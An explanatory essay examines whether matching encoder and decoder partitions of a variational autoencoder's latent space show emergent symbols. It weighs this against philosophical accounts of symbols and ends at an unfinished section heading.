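# Whether Agreement Between Encoder and Decoder Partitions of a Latent Space Is Evidence of Emergent Symbols

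## The question and the background it needs

An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Each list is a point in a continuous space, called the latent space, which has no built-in boundaries. A researcher can still divide that space into numbered regions in two ways, either by looking at where the encoder puts the data or by looking at what the decoder produces from each point. Suppose the two numberings match on 95% of the points tested. This report asks whether such a match is evidence that the network has developed symbols, meaning a small vocabulary that the encoder produces and the decoder interprets, without being trained to do so.

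That conclusion may be true of some networks, but the 95% agreement does not establish it. To understand why, the reader needs some background on how these networks work and where the two numberings come from.

### Encoder, decoder and latent space

Most current generators of images, sound and video work on compressed signals rather than directly on pixels or waveforms. In *Generative modelling in latent space*, Dieleman (2025) explains that an autoencoder first compresses the signal, a second model learns to produce compressed signals, and the autoencoder's decoder turns those back into images, sound or video. Dieleman also notes that these latents (short for points in latent space) represent no known physical quantity. So there are no known correct answers against which to check an interpretation of them.

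Suppose we have several thousand small black-and-white drawings, each of a circle, a triangle or a square, and no two quite alike. The latent space has two dimensions, so we can picture it as a sheet of paper. The encoder maps each drawing to a point on the sheet. The decoder produces a drawing from any point, including points the encoder has never mapped a drawing to.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of model at issue here, the encoder maps a drawing to a probability distribution rather than a single point. The distribution is usually a Gaussian, which on the sheet looks like an ink blot, dark in the middle and fading outwards. This distribution, called the posterior, describes where the latent may lie once the input is known. (Strictly, it approximates the exact posterior, which Bayes' rule would derive from the decoder but which is generally too hard to compute.) The prior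 describes where a latent may lie before any input is known, and is normally one broad Gaussian centred on the middle of the sheet. A posterior draw is a point picked at random from one drawing's blot. The decoder uses only that point to compute the probability that each pixel is black.

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together so as to raise a single quantity, averaged over the data. For a drawing $x$ and a latent $z$ it is, in the form that *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) gives,

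$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's blot for $x$, $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to $x$ when it starts from $z$, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The left-hand term is the reconstruction term, which measures how probable the original drawing is when the decoder starts from points drawn from the blot. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Its average over the data is the rate, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero when the blot is identical to the prior. With a prior of width 1 in each direction, a blot of width 0.5 centred two units from the middle of the sheet has a divergence of about 2.6 nats, and narrowing the blot to 0.1 raises the divergence to about 5.6 nats.

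The two terms conflict. Reconstruction improves when blots are small and far apart, because the decoder can then tell the drawings from one another, while the rate falls when blots are broad and near the middle. The usual compromise is to give similar drawings overlapping blots, because a sample that lands in a similar drawing's blot does little harm to reconstruction. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the drawing. The difference between the two is called the variational gap.

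Neither term of the objective refers to labels, clusters or codes, but the objective does tie the encoder and decoder together. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe a VAE as two coupled models with separate parameters, in which the encoder is an approximate inverse of the decoder. A match between their partitions is worth reporting because nothing forces two models with separate parameters to divide the latent space alike. However, the coupling makes some agreement to be expected even where nobody would speak of symbols.

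The aggregate posterior is the average of the encoder's distributions for all the drawings. It is the distribution of a latent point chosen by picking a drawing at random and then sampling from the encoder's distribution for that drawing. It shows which parts of the latent space the data occupy. In the invented example, it might have three separate clusters, one for each shape, or a single smooth peak in which the shapes overlap.

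### Two maps of one space

A partition divides the latent space into non-overlapping cells and gives each cell a label from 1 to K. A space can be partitioned this way even if it has no natural divisions.

*Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, May 2026) proposed laying two partitions over the latent space of one VAE and comparing them. Yusuke Hayashi, of the Artificial Life Institute and the AI Alignment Network, took the idea from communication engineering, where a message can be misread even on a noiseless line if the sender and receiver use different codebooks. The metrics usually logged during VAE training show whether a set of codes is in use. Hayashi wanted to know whether the decoder treats each code as the encoder does.

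In rough terms, we make the encoder's map of the sheet of paper by finding three heaps in the aggregate posterior and drawing a border wherever a point becomes more likely to belong to the next heap. We make the decoder's map by decoding the centre of each heap to get three reference drawings, then labelling every point on the sheet by the reference that its own decoded drawing most resembles. The decoder's map therefore takes its reference points from the encoder's side. Agreement is the probability that both maps give the same label to a point sampled from the aggregate posterior.

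The measured agreement depends on where the points come from. In a follow-up of October 2026, *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, Hayashi trained five VAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used ten codes. Mean agreement was 0.770 on samples from the aggregate posterior and 0.525 on samples from the prior, which supplies the latents when the model generates new images. Agreement depends even more on how the researcher draws the maps. Across 240 trained VAEs in the same paper, switching between four ways of drawing them, without changing the network, changed agreement by a median of 0.565. A figure such as "95% agreement" therefore means very little unless the researcher also states how the maps were drawn and where the points came from.

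### Why people read a continuous space as a code

Some of the reasons are practical. Clustering latents sorts unlabelled items into kinds, which helps with retrieval. In conditional generation, a user can choose the kind of output by picking a region and decoding from it. Discreteness has also had engineering advantages. Dieleman recounts that image generators which produce a picture piece by piece once worked much better on discrete inputs. This helped the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a finite codebook.

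Interpretability researchers have a further motive for using discrete codes, which is that it is hard to make testable claims about a continuous vector. If two video clips both receive code 5, the shared code implies that the clips are alike in some respect, which researchers can test. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) makes this case for discrete codes, which can be reused and compared across inputs.

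If the codes were symbols, a researcher could compile a dictionary of their meanings once and use it to interpret the model's internal states, or swap one code for another and predict how the output would change. It would also be striking that a vocabulary had formed during training when nothing in the objective called for one. If the codes are not symbols, the same dictionary mostly describes borders that the researcher drew. Two nearly identical latents on either side of a border get different entries, so anyone relying on the dictionary would mistake a slight difference in the model for a sharp one.

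People already use the word "symbol" freely. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025), in which artificial agents communicate through a VQ-VAE, calls the codebook a "Shared Symbol System". Whether or not the codes count as symbols, their discreteness is not emergent if "emergent" means present in the trained model although neither the training objective nor the architecture requires it, because the designers built the codebook into the model.

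Liu's own experiment is a harder case. Liu froze the encoder of V-JEPA 2, a video model trained to predict hidden parts of clips in latent space, and fitted a codebook of eight entries to the encoder's continuous latents. The mix of codes differed between contrasting categories of action (p < 10⁻⁴ in all three comparisons). Liu argues that because the encoder stays frozen, any symbolic structure in the codes is due entirely to the encoder.

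That seems half right. The way the codes vary with the video must come from the encoder, but the division into eight need not, because the fitted codebook returns one of eight indices for any vector it is given. Liu acknowledges that the method itself has a "cluster-forcing geometry". The small size of the effect is consistent with this. The codes carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits about the category of action, where eight codes can hold 3 bits, and Liu describes the differences as graded rather than categorical. Liu also accepts that an index such as 5 has no intrinsic meaning. The experiment has no decoder, so there is no second map and no agreement to measure. It does show how easily people can call the regions of a smooth space "symbols" once someone has numbered them.

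### Three questions to keep apart

Hayashi's results make the symbolic reading attractive. In one long training run on synthetic data, agreement rose from 0.245 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.548 after 70,000 and 0.980 after 200,000. Plotted side by side, the two maps start out quite different and gradually come to match, which looks very much like two parties settling on a common code.

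Hayashi nevertheless does not infer emergent symbols from agreement. The May paper lists "that high agreement alone evidences emergent symbols" among the things it does not claim, and a note in an appendix, headed "Agreement is not emergence", gives collapse as the reason. If encoder and decoder both end up using a single code, their labels always match, so the match is uninformative. This reason is sound but narrow, because it does not apply to a model that actively uses ten codes. Even then, we cannot infer emergent symbols from agreement, because "the network has emergent symbols" combines three questions that have separate answers.

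One question is whether the two labellings match, which a researcher can check by applying both rules to a set of points and counting the agreements. Since "training never asks for agreement", as Hayashi puts it, a high count is a real finding about the trained model. But the finding is about partitions that a researcher drew, with a number of cells that the researcher chose. Hayashi acknowledges this by calling a codebook "an operational statistic, not a primitive discrete latent variable".

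Another question is whether the model's latent space would have discrete units even if nobody had partitioned it. For example, there might be empty gaps between clusters of encoded points, or the decoder's output might hardly change within a cell and jump at its edge. The encoder and decoder partitions can agree without any such structure. Hayashi points out that in a VAE trained to an exact optimum, the aggregate posterior can equal the prior, in which case it has a single smooth peak and no separate clusters.

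Agreement between the two maps can be high when the latents have no discrete units, and zero when they do. Suppose the three shapes are replaced by a series of drawings that changes evenly from a circle to a square as the corners sharpen, and that the latents lie evenly along a line one unit long. The encoder's map divides the line into three equal parts. The decoder is slightly uneven, so both borders in its map fall 0.025 further along. The maps then differ only on two short segments that together hold 5% of the latents, and agreement is 95%. Yet the series has no breaks, and dividing it into four or seven parts would have been just as natural. Now suppose instead that the latents form three clusters with empty space between them, and that the decoder's map has the same three cells as the encoder's but with the numbers shifted by one. Agreement is then zero, although the units are fully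 discrete.

The remaining question is whether the units, if there are any, work as symbols, meaning that they stand for something and that something in the system uses them that way. Communication theory set this question aside from the start. Hayashi recalls that Claude Shannon, in 1948, assumed that sender and receiver share a codebook, and that Warren Weaver, a year later, put the meaning of the symbols on a separate level. Sender and receiver can share a code perfectly, and it can still be unclear what the code is about, or whether it is about anything. Clean separation between the units doesn't settle the question either, since a stack of sieves can reliably sort gravel into distinct sizes without making the piles symbols.

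## What would make a latent code a symbol

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what something must do to count as a symbol. On the weakest accounts, a reader only has to be able to recognise the same mark reliably. On stronger accounts, the mark must also carry information about something, be used by the system itself, have a meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter, be shared by several agents, or combine with other symbols. These requirements don't form a strict hierarchy (a traffic light is a shared convention that hardly combines with anything), but the later ones tend to be harder to meet. Agreement between the encoder's and decoder's maps comes close to testing the weakest requirement and has little bearing on the others.

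### Reliable types

Chess pieces are symbols in the most minimal sense. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes a formal system as a game with tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves are allowed. Two tokens belong to the same type if swapping them would not change which moves are legal, so pawns are all the same type even in a chess set where each is a different figurine. Haugeland also requires every relevant feature to be perfectly definite. In peg solitaire, for example, a peg is either in a hole or not. None of these requirements depends on what the tokens mean, so chess and algebra equally count as formal systems.

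In another essay of the same year, *Analog and Analog*, Haugeland applied the idea to devices. Under normal conditions, a digital device can write a token and later read it back as the same type without error. Lavagnino, in *Digital and Analog Texts*, explains this through copying. A copy of a digital file is indistinguishable from the original, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy gets worse. Computer circuits make perfect copying possible by continually pushing voltages towards a high or a low level and away from the range in between, where one value could be mistaken for the other.

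Hayashi describes the two code maps in words similar to Haugeland's. The encoder's map gives the code that a latent is "written as", and the decoder's map gives the code it is "read as". But both maps label a single point once, and nothing is copied, so their agreement is not the success rate of Haugeland's write-and-read cycle.

In the earlier series of drawings that changes evenly from a circle to a square, the latents are spread along a line one unit long, divided into three equal cells. If the encoder's blot for each drawing has a width of 0.1, two points drawn from the same blot are about 0.11 apart on average. That is also roughly the chance that a given border falls between them, and there are two borders. So when both points are looked up on the encoder's map, the same drawing gets two different codes in more than a fifth of cases, even though agreement between the encoder's and decoder's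 maps is 95%.

Haugeland's definition of a type suggests another test. If the codes are types, any two latents in the same cell should be interchangeable. But the decoder receives the latent's exact position, not its code, and its output may vary with every small difference. Lavagnino recounts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a clock dial, which is analog or digital depending on how people read it. The hands move continuously, but people often read only whole minutes. If the decoder draws sharper corners as latents move to the right within a cell, it is using the latent space like an analog dial, wherever the researcher has drawn the cell boundaries.

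In *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman sets two conditions on the marks in a notation. The first is disjointness, which means that no mark may belong to two characters. The second is finite differentiation, which means that for any two characters, it must be possible in principle to tell that a mark does not belong to one of them. Goodman's example of a scheme that fails the second condition is a set of straight lines in which any difference in length, however small, makes a different character, so no measurement could settle which character a line belongs to.

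A code map meets the disjointness condition automatically, because it gives each point one label. Whether it meets finite differentiation depends on where the latents lie. If they form clusters with wide gaps between them, a rough measurement is enough to identify each one's label. If they crowd right up to a border, some will be too close to it for any given instrument to determine which side they are on. Agreement is only a partial guide to how many latents lie near a border. Two slightly different maps disagree near borders, so low agreement can mean that many latents lie there. But two maps with identical borders agree everywhere, however many latents lie near them.

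Disagreement between the two partitions is not conclusive evidence against symbols either. In *A Refutation of Goodman's Type-Token Theory of Notation*, Dilworth (2003) imagines a night-club owner who also sells stationery and paints "din" on clear plastic, so that the sign reads "nib" from behind. Dilworth concludes that which word the marks spell depends partly on how a community reads them, not on their physical form alone. By the same reasoning, a latent that gets code 3 from one map and code 5 from the other might belong to two notations rather than to none.

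Haugeland's treatment of equivalent games supports the same conclusion. Peg solitaire is essentially the same formal system as a game of moving lettered dominoes between two baskets, because only the pattern of moves matters. So the two maps whose numbers differ only by a shift of one pick out the same types, although their agreement is zero. Hayashi has a practical reason to count the raw numbers anyway, since a program that writes code 3 needs to get code 3 back. That is a good reason for an engineer to care about agreement, but it doesn't justify making matching numbers a condition of being a symbol.

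Clean separation would not make the latents digital in every sense. In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis describes a computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. He calls it analog even if a switch with many fixed positions sets the resistance. The values are discrete, but the amount of resistance still represents the number. Similarly, a latent space could have empty gaps and still represent the thickness of a pen stroke by position along an axis.

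### Signals

The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, which follows Haugeland, reserves the word "symbol" for tokens that stand for something in the world. A chess pawn is not a symbol in this sense, because it stands for nothing outside the game. The simplest account of how a token might come to stand for something is the signalling game, which Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969).

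Suppose a sender sees a circle or a square, each half of the time, and raises flag 1 or flag 2. A receiver sees only the flag and has to draw the shape. The sender has four possible rules (always flag 1, always flag 2, and the two ways of matching flags to shapes), and so does the receiver. Two of the sixteen combinations succeed every time. Flag 1 goes with circles in one and with squares in the other. Nothing about the flags favours either combination, so the meaning of flag 1 is a matter of convention. The players can also get stuck succeeding only half of the time. If the sender always raises flag 1 and the receiver always draws a circle, neither can do better by changing only their own rule.

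Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), measured what a signal conveys by how much it changes the probability of each state. For a state $s$ and a signal $m$, the change in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s\mid m)}{P(s)}.$$

Suppose the sender raises flag 1 for 90% of circles and 10% of squares. Flag 1 then raises the probability of a circle from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of 0.85 bits, and lowers the probability of a square from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −2.32 bits. The average of these changes, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.53 bits of information. A perfect signal would carry 1 bit, and a flag that is always raised carries none, like the latent code of a collapsed VAE.

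Agreement does not measure this quantity even in a model that uses all its codes, because it is calculated from latents without regard to which drawing each one came from. Suppose we take a trained VAE and give every drawing the blot of another drawing chosen at random. The aggregate posterior stays the same because it is an average over all drawings. Both maps also stay the same, so agreement does not change. But the encoder's codes now carry almost no information about the shape in the input. The problem would be obvious from the terrible reconstructions, but not from agreement.

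Good communication doesn't require agreement either. Hayashi constructs two VAEs that both reconstruct every input perfectly, with agreement of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Both succeed completely by Lewis's standard, which is whether the receiver does the right thing.

This account is fairly easy to satisfy. *Searching for internal symbols underlying deep learning* (2024) assigns discrete labels, which it calls symbols, to the hidden layers of the image classifier ResNet18. Some labels occurred with a broad range of images and others only with particular classes, and the labels helped to predict the classifier's answers on test images. They are therefore informative signals in Skyrms's sense. However, many of the labels could be merged, and the accuracy of the predictions did not depend much on the exact number of labels, which is hard to reconcile with the network having a definite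 vocabulary. Tree rings also carry information, in their case about past rainfall, but they are not symbols on any of the more demanding accounts.

Researchers on emergent communication train neural networks to play Lewis's game. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which a sender network observes something and produces a message, and a receiver network tries to reconstruct the observation from it. Training rewards the pair for good reconstructions, which raises a lower bound on the information that messages carry about observations.

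The resemblance to a VAE is close, but in a VAE both the discreteness and the meaning would have to emerge. As Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, the agents usually start with discrete tokens that mean nothing and come to agree on uses for them. The experimenter therefore provides the discreteness, and only the meaning emerges.

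### Physical symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, set a higher standard in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). Their symbols are physical patterns that a machine can assemble into larger expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, and the machine must be able to carry out that process, which Newell and Simon call interpretation. A program instruction to add two stored numbers involves both abilities, because it designates the numbers and the machine executes it.

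On this account, the machine itself has to use the symbol. *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind* (Epp, 1993) separates systems that people can describe in symbols from systems that use symbols. Epp notes that a computer can model a gust of wind in binary, but nobody thinks the wind computes with ones and zeros. Epp adds that neural networks are hard to interpret as using symbols because they lack disjoint, finitely differentiated elements.

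A code map shows that people can describe a latent space in symbols, and agreement compares two such descriptions. Two meteorologists may assign every wind the same number on a force scale. Their agreement is good evidence that their scales are consistent, but not that numbers play any part in how the wind works. The analogy is imperfect because one of the two maps comes from what the decoder produces. But in an ordinary VAE, the researcher computes the code afterwards, and no part of the network takes it as input.

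An intervention would be more informative than measuring agreement between the partitions. We can replace each latent with the centre of its cell, so that only the code is left, and check whether the decoder still produces the right output. A VQ-VAE passes this test by design. An ordinary VAE might pass for some features and fail for others. If it kept the right digit but lost the slant of the handwriting, that would be evidence that the code is enough for the decoder to determine the digit.

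Interpretation fits less well, because the decoder applies one fixed function to whatever it receives rather than looking up a procedure and running it. If a latent counted as an instruction to the decoder to draw something, the position of a volume knob would count as an instruction too.

### Grounded symbols

Computer programs easily meet Newell and Simon's standard, and some philosophers think this shows the standard is too low. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a program that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. Whatever meaning the program's symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.

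Harnad proposed connecting basic symbols to the senses. A system would first learn to pick out the features that all horses share, for example, and the symbol "horse" would name the resulting category. Luc Steels argued in 2008 that researchers had already solved the problem, pointing to robots that formed their own colour categories and colour names by playing language games about objects they could see. In a 2005 review of fifteen years of attempts, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a much stricter requirement, that nobody supply the system with meanings, either built in or added later. They found that no existing proposal met it.

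In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that grounding depends on whether an internal state carries information about something in the world and whether learning or evolution selected it for doing so. In their view, a connection to the senses is not crucial.

A VAE fits Harnad's account fairly well. Its encoder works directly on images, and a cluster containing the latents of all the circles and no other shapes is close to what Harnad meant by a learned category. But agreement doesn't measure whether the cells correspond to circles or to anything else. The shuffled VAE described above has no link between the encoder's codes and the shapes, yet its agreement is unchanged.

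Experiments in which the researcher supplies part of the answer have trouble meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition. In the main runs of the May paper, Hayashi set the number of codes to the known number of classes, and describes this as an evaluation protocol rather than a way of finding how many units the model has. So if a VAE trained on ten digits has ten codes, that number came from the researcher. Mollo and Millière's condition raises a different problem. Training selected the latent vectors for their contribution to reconstruction, but nothing selected the codes, which did not exist until someone fitted them. A defender could reply that training selected the clusters and the codes merely name them, which is fair if there are clusters.

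"Grounded" has a weaker meaning in research on emergent communication. Bailey and colleagues call a language grounded in an environment if its messages pick out features of the environment, such as colour or size. This is close to the signalling account, and a claim that latent codes are grounded in this sense should not be taken as an answer to Harnad.

### Shared conventions

Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded the modern study of signs, held that a sign involves three things, which Taniguchi and colleagues summarise as the sign, the object it signifies, and an interpretant that determines how the two correspond. Peirce also distinguished symbols, which signify by convention or habit, from other signs. The word "fire" is a symbol, whereas a portrait signifies by likeness and smoke signifies fire by physical connection. A latent code that the encoder reliably produces for circles could signify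 them only by physical connection, as smoke signifies fire.

A VAE's latent code is still conventional in one respect. Two VAEs trained from different random starts may place circles in different parts of the latent space, and either arrangement works as long as the encoder and decoder of one model share it. Lewis found the same kind of arbitrariness in the flags. But a VAE lacks a community, because its encoder and decoder train together and are never paired with others.

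Taniguchi and colleagues regard this as a serious omission. In their framework, collective predictive coding, each agent learns a model of the world from its own experience, and a language forms as many agents settle on signs that help them predict the world together. They consider Lewis's game too limited to explain this because it usually has two players with fixed roles. Comparing the codes of separately trained models would be a modest step towards testing VAEs on this account. Hayashi's May paper outlines an experiment with two VAEs but leaves it for future work.

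Adam Santoro and colleagues, in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), look for convention in an agent's behaviour. An agent that uses symbols well can adopt other people's conventions, invent new ones, and change a symbol's meaning when that becomes useful. They treat these abilities as matters of degree. A VAE with fixed weights has none of them, however closely its encoder and decoder partitions agree, because there is no way to introduce a new use for code 3 and have the decoder respond accordingly.

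*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) also treats symbols primarily as tools for communication between agents, but it allows an agent to use them internally to communicate with itself. The purpose of this self-communication is to formulate, describe and justify patterns of neural activity. A VAE's encoder and decoder could be seen as an agent communicating with itself, but carrying an image from one to the other, as the latents do, is a much simpler task.

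### Combinatorial symbols

The most demanding accounts start from how thoughts are built from parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that builds thoughts out of symbols gets both abilities at once. They claimed that in the neural networks of the time, having one ability did not guarantee having the other, so those networks were not viable models of the mind.

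Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum brought the argument up to date in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They list six properties that tend to go together in language-like representations:

- discrete constituents, so that a representation has separable parts
- role-filler independence, so that a part keeps its identity when it moves to another position
- predicate-argument structure, as when "red" applies to "ball"
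- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- inferential promiscuity, meaning that many different kinds of reasoning can use the representation
- abstract content, which is not tied to how something looks or sounds

High agreement doesn't quite support even the first item, because a code map gives one label to the whole latent. Suppose each drawing now has two shapes side by side, each a circle, a triangle or a square. Nine codes could distinguish the nine possible drawings with perfect agreement. But if "circle on the left, square on the right" is code 2 and "square on the left, circle on the right" is code 6, the codes don't reflect what the two drawings have in common. A combinatorial code would have three labels for shapes and two for positions, and a circle would have the same label on either side.

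A combinatorial code can therefore represent cases the system has not met. If training never included a triangle on the left, a code built from shapes and positions can still represent one, but a list of labels for whole drawings has no entry for it.

### Whether neural networks need symbols

Neural networks have since become good at many things that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this undermines the old inference from behaviour to symbols. Large language models combine familiar ideas in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If networks that compute with continuous vectors can do this, the same abilities in people are weaker evidence for symbols in the mind.

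Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols by using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the processes by which it solves it. Symbols may be the right way to describe the problem even if the processes are continuous. For a VAE, "sorting digits into ten kinds" could be a good description of part of what the network achieves, even if there are not ten symbols inside it.

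They also point out that networks show these abilities after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. A similar concern applies to MNIST, a dataset often used to test VAEs. Its handwritten digits are themselves symbols, and people designed numerals to be easy to tell apart. If a VAE's latents for the digits form separate clusters, the separation may come from the numerals rather than from any tendency of the network to form symbols.

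McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside the networks instead of at their behaviour. (McCoy is also one of the five authors of the 2025 paper.) Their hypothesis is that a network represents a structure by pairing fillers, such as "cats", with roles, such as "subject". Simply adding up vectors for words would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. So each filler $i$ has a vector $f_i$ and its role has a vector $r_i$, and the representation is

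$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the filler to its role. $W$ then stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it. In the simplest case, with A = 1 and C = 3, CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3].

They fitted this formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced the real vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network behaved as before. It mostly did, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in the large language models they studied. They could also change a single part of a structure. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" went with the lawyer, the network behaved as though it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the language model GPT-OSS, such interventions worked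 about 90% of the time on average.

This is much better evidence than agreement between two partitions, because a bad formula would have broken the network's behaviour. Like partitions, the method is limited because the researchers had to propose the fillers and roles themselves. Several related schemes would also fit equally well.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only realise them approximately. As evidence, they cite the imperfect interventions and a separate model that they trained to recover a sentence from GPT-OSS's internal vectors. That model was right 71% of the time with the real vectors from the middle layer and 96% of the time with the formula's tidier versions. Its accuracy is good evidence that the structure is present in the vectors, though the interventions are better evidence that GPT-OSS relies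 on it.

Limitivism, for McCoy and colleagues, requires the way a network represents and processes structure to approach a symbolic limit. Agreement that climbs towards 1 during training, as it did in Hayashi's long run, is not enough to show this, because two maps can come to match while the decoder still responds to every small difference within a cell.

| Account | Requirement | Relevant evidence |
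|---|---|---|
| Reliable types | A reader can recognise tokens of the same type again, without borderline cases | Repeated draws from one input keep their code; latents in one cell are interchangeable for the decoder; few latents lie near borders; the two maps agree once their labels are matched |
| Signals | A token changes the probabilities of states of the world | Information that the codes carry about a stated property of the input |
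| Physical symbols | The system itself uses the token to act on an object or carry out a process | Output stays right when only the code is left, and changes predictably when the code changes |
| Grounded symbols | The token's meaning does not come from an outside interpreter | Codes track things in the world although nobody supplied the categories or their number |
| Shared conventions | Several agents use the token by a convention that could have been different | Separately trained agents adopt each other's codes, invent new ones and revise them |
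| Combinatorial symbols | Tokens are parts of larger structures and keep their identity in new positions | Several codes per input; success on new combinations; edits to one part that leave the others alone |

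## Definitions that claim no human-readable meaning

Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by defining their terms operationally, that is, by how they are measured. A shoe size, for example, is whatever number a particular measuring device gives for a foot. Similarly, a researcher can define how a decoder "reads" a code by a rule for filling in a table, and leave open whether anyone could say what the code means.

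### Transmission without meaning

Communication engineers have worked this way since the 1940s. Claude Shannon's theory deals with how accurately messages can be transmitted when the sender and receiver share a codebook. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called this level A, the technical problem. Level B is whether the symbols convey the intended meaning, and level C is whether the meaning affects the receiver's conduct as the sender wanted.

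At level A, information measures how much choice the sender has. Weaver imagines a source with only two possible messages, for example the text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the sender is equally free to choose either, the choice amounts to one bit, and the transmitter can send 0 for the Bible and 1 for "Yes". The shared codebook is a large assumption, because the transmitter never sends the Bible's text and the receiver must already have a copy and know that 0 refers to it.

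Weaver also explained why matching words do not settle level B. If Mr. Y asks "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X replies "Certainly, I do", Mr. X may not have understood the question. Weaver repeats the exchange with the question in Polish and the answer in Japanese to make this easier to believe. He thought that explanations could reduce the difficulty, but never remove it, if people had already made the wording reasonably clear "by operational means". Weaver therefore allowed that meaning could be tested, though a fitting reply is not enough to test it.

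### The codebook as a statistic

Hayashi applies this vocabulary to the two halves of one network. The May paper uses the word "semantics" "only in this operational sense, not as human-interpretable meaning". The operational sense is how the decoder's map labels the latents to which the encoder's map has given a certain code. If $P(i,j)$ is the share of latents with encoder code $i$ and decoder code $j$, then the share of code $i$ that the decoder reads as code $j$ is

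$$K_{e\to d}(j\mid i)=\frac{P(i,j)}{\sum_{j'}P(i,j')}.$$

Suppose the encoder assigns code 2 to 300 latents, and the decoder's map assigns code 2 to 270 of them and code 3 to the other 30. Encoder code 2 then corresponds to decoder code 2 in 90% of cases and to decoder code 3 in 10%. In Hayashi's sense, those percentages are the whole semantics of encoder code 2, whether or not anyone knows that the latents came from drawings of triangles.

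There is some reason to call this "semantics". The decoder receives exactly the latent that the encoder's distribution produced, so nothing goes wrong at level A. If the two maps label that latent differently, this looks like a problem at level B, where a message arrives intact and the receiver takes it in another sense. But the joint code table compares labels, not the meanings that level B concerns. Low agreement also does not imply the limit on meaning that Weaver derived from limits on transmission. He argued that no meaning can depend on a distinction that never arrives, but the decoder receives the whole latent however badly the maps match.

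When Hayashi calls a codebook an "operational statistic", the idea is that a fixed rule computes the code from the latent, much as a census computes an age band from a date of birth. There are many possible rules. An appendix to the May paper lists four notions of a codebook:

- Density codes are the peaks of the latent distribution, like the heaps on the sheet of paper.
- Concentration codes are clusters of the individual blots, so drawings share a code if their blots fall in the same place.
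- Metastable codes come from a random walk. Starting from a latent, we pick a drawing that could have produced it, sample a new latent from that drawing's blot, and repeat. A code is a region that the walk takes a long time to leave.
- Information-optimal codes are the labels that carry the most information about which input a latent came from, given a limit on the number of codes or on their entropy.

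Hayashi notes that these notions generally differ and coincide only under additional assumptions, such as well-separated clusters. Separation alone is not always enough. Suppose 90% of the drawings are circles, 5% are triangles and 5% are squares, and each shape forms a heap of very small blots far from the other heaps. The density notion gives one code per shape, and these codes carry 0.57 bits about which drawing went in. Three equally common codes would carry 1.58 bits, so the information-optimal notion splits the circles. Two of its codes each cover a third of all the drawings, all circles, and the third code covers the remaining circles and all the triangles and squares.

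Both sets of codes are codebooks under the operational definition, and the encoder and decoder maps could match closely on either, but people are likely to call only the density codes symbols for shapes. So "the network's codebook" is ambiguous until the researcher says which notion they mean.

### Linking codes to the world

Hayashi's definition relates one label to another, whereas Liu relates labels to what is in the input. In Liu's view, any meaning an index has must come from the physical conditions that consistently produce it. Liu therefore tests whether the mix of codes differs between categories of action chosen to contrast in some physical respect, such as the angle of a grasp.

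The shuffled VAE of the previous section, in which every drawing has some other drawing's blot, keeps its agreement but would fail Liu's test, so the test measures something that agreement does not. However, a significant result only shows that the codes depend on the category. Liu says the tests do not establish what the symbols mean, and accepts that the categories are proxies, since two kinds of action may differ in much more than the grasp.

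### Representation and the possibility of error

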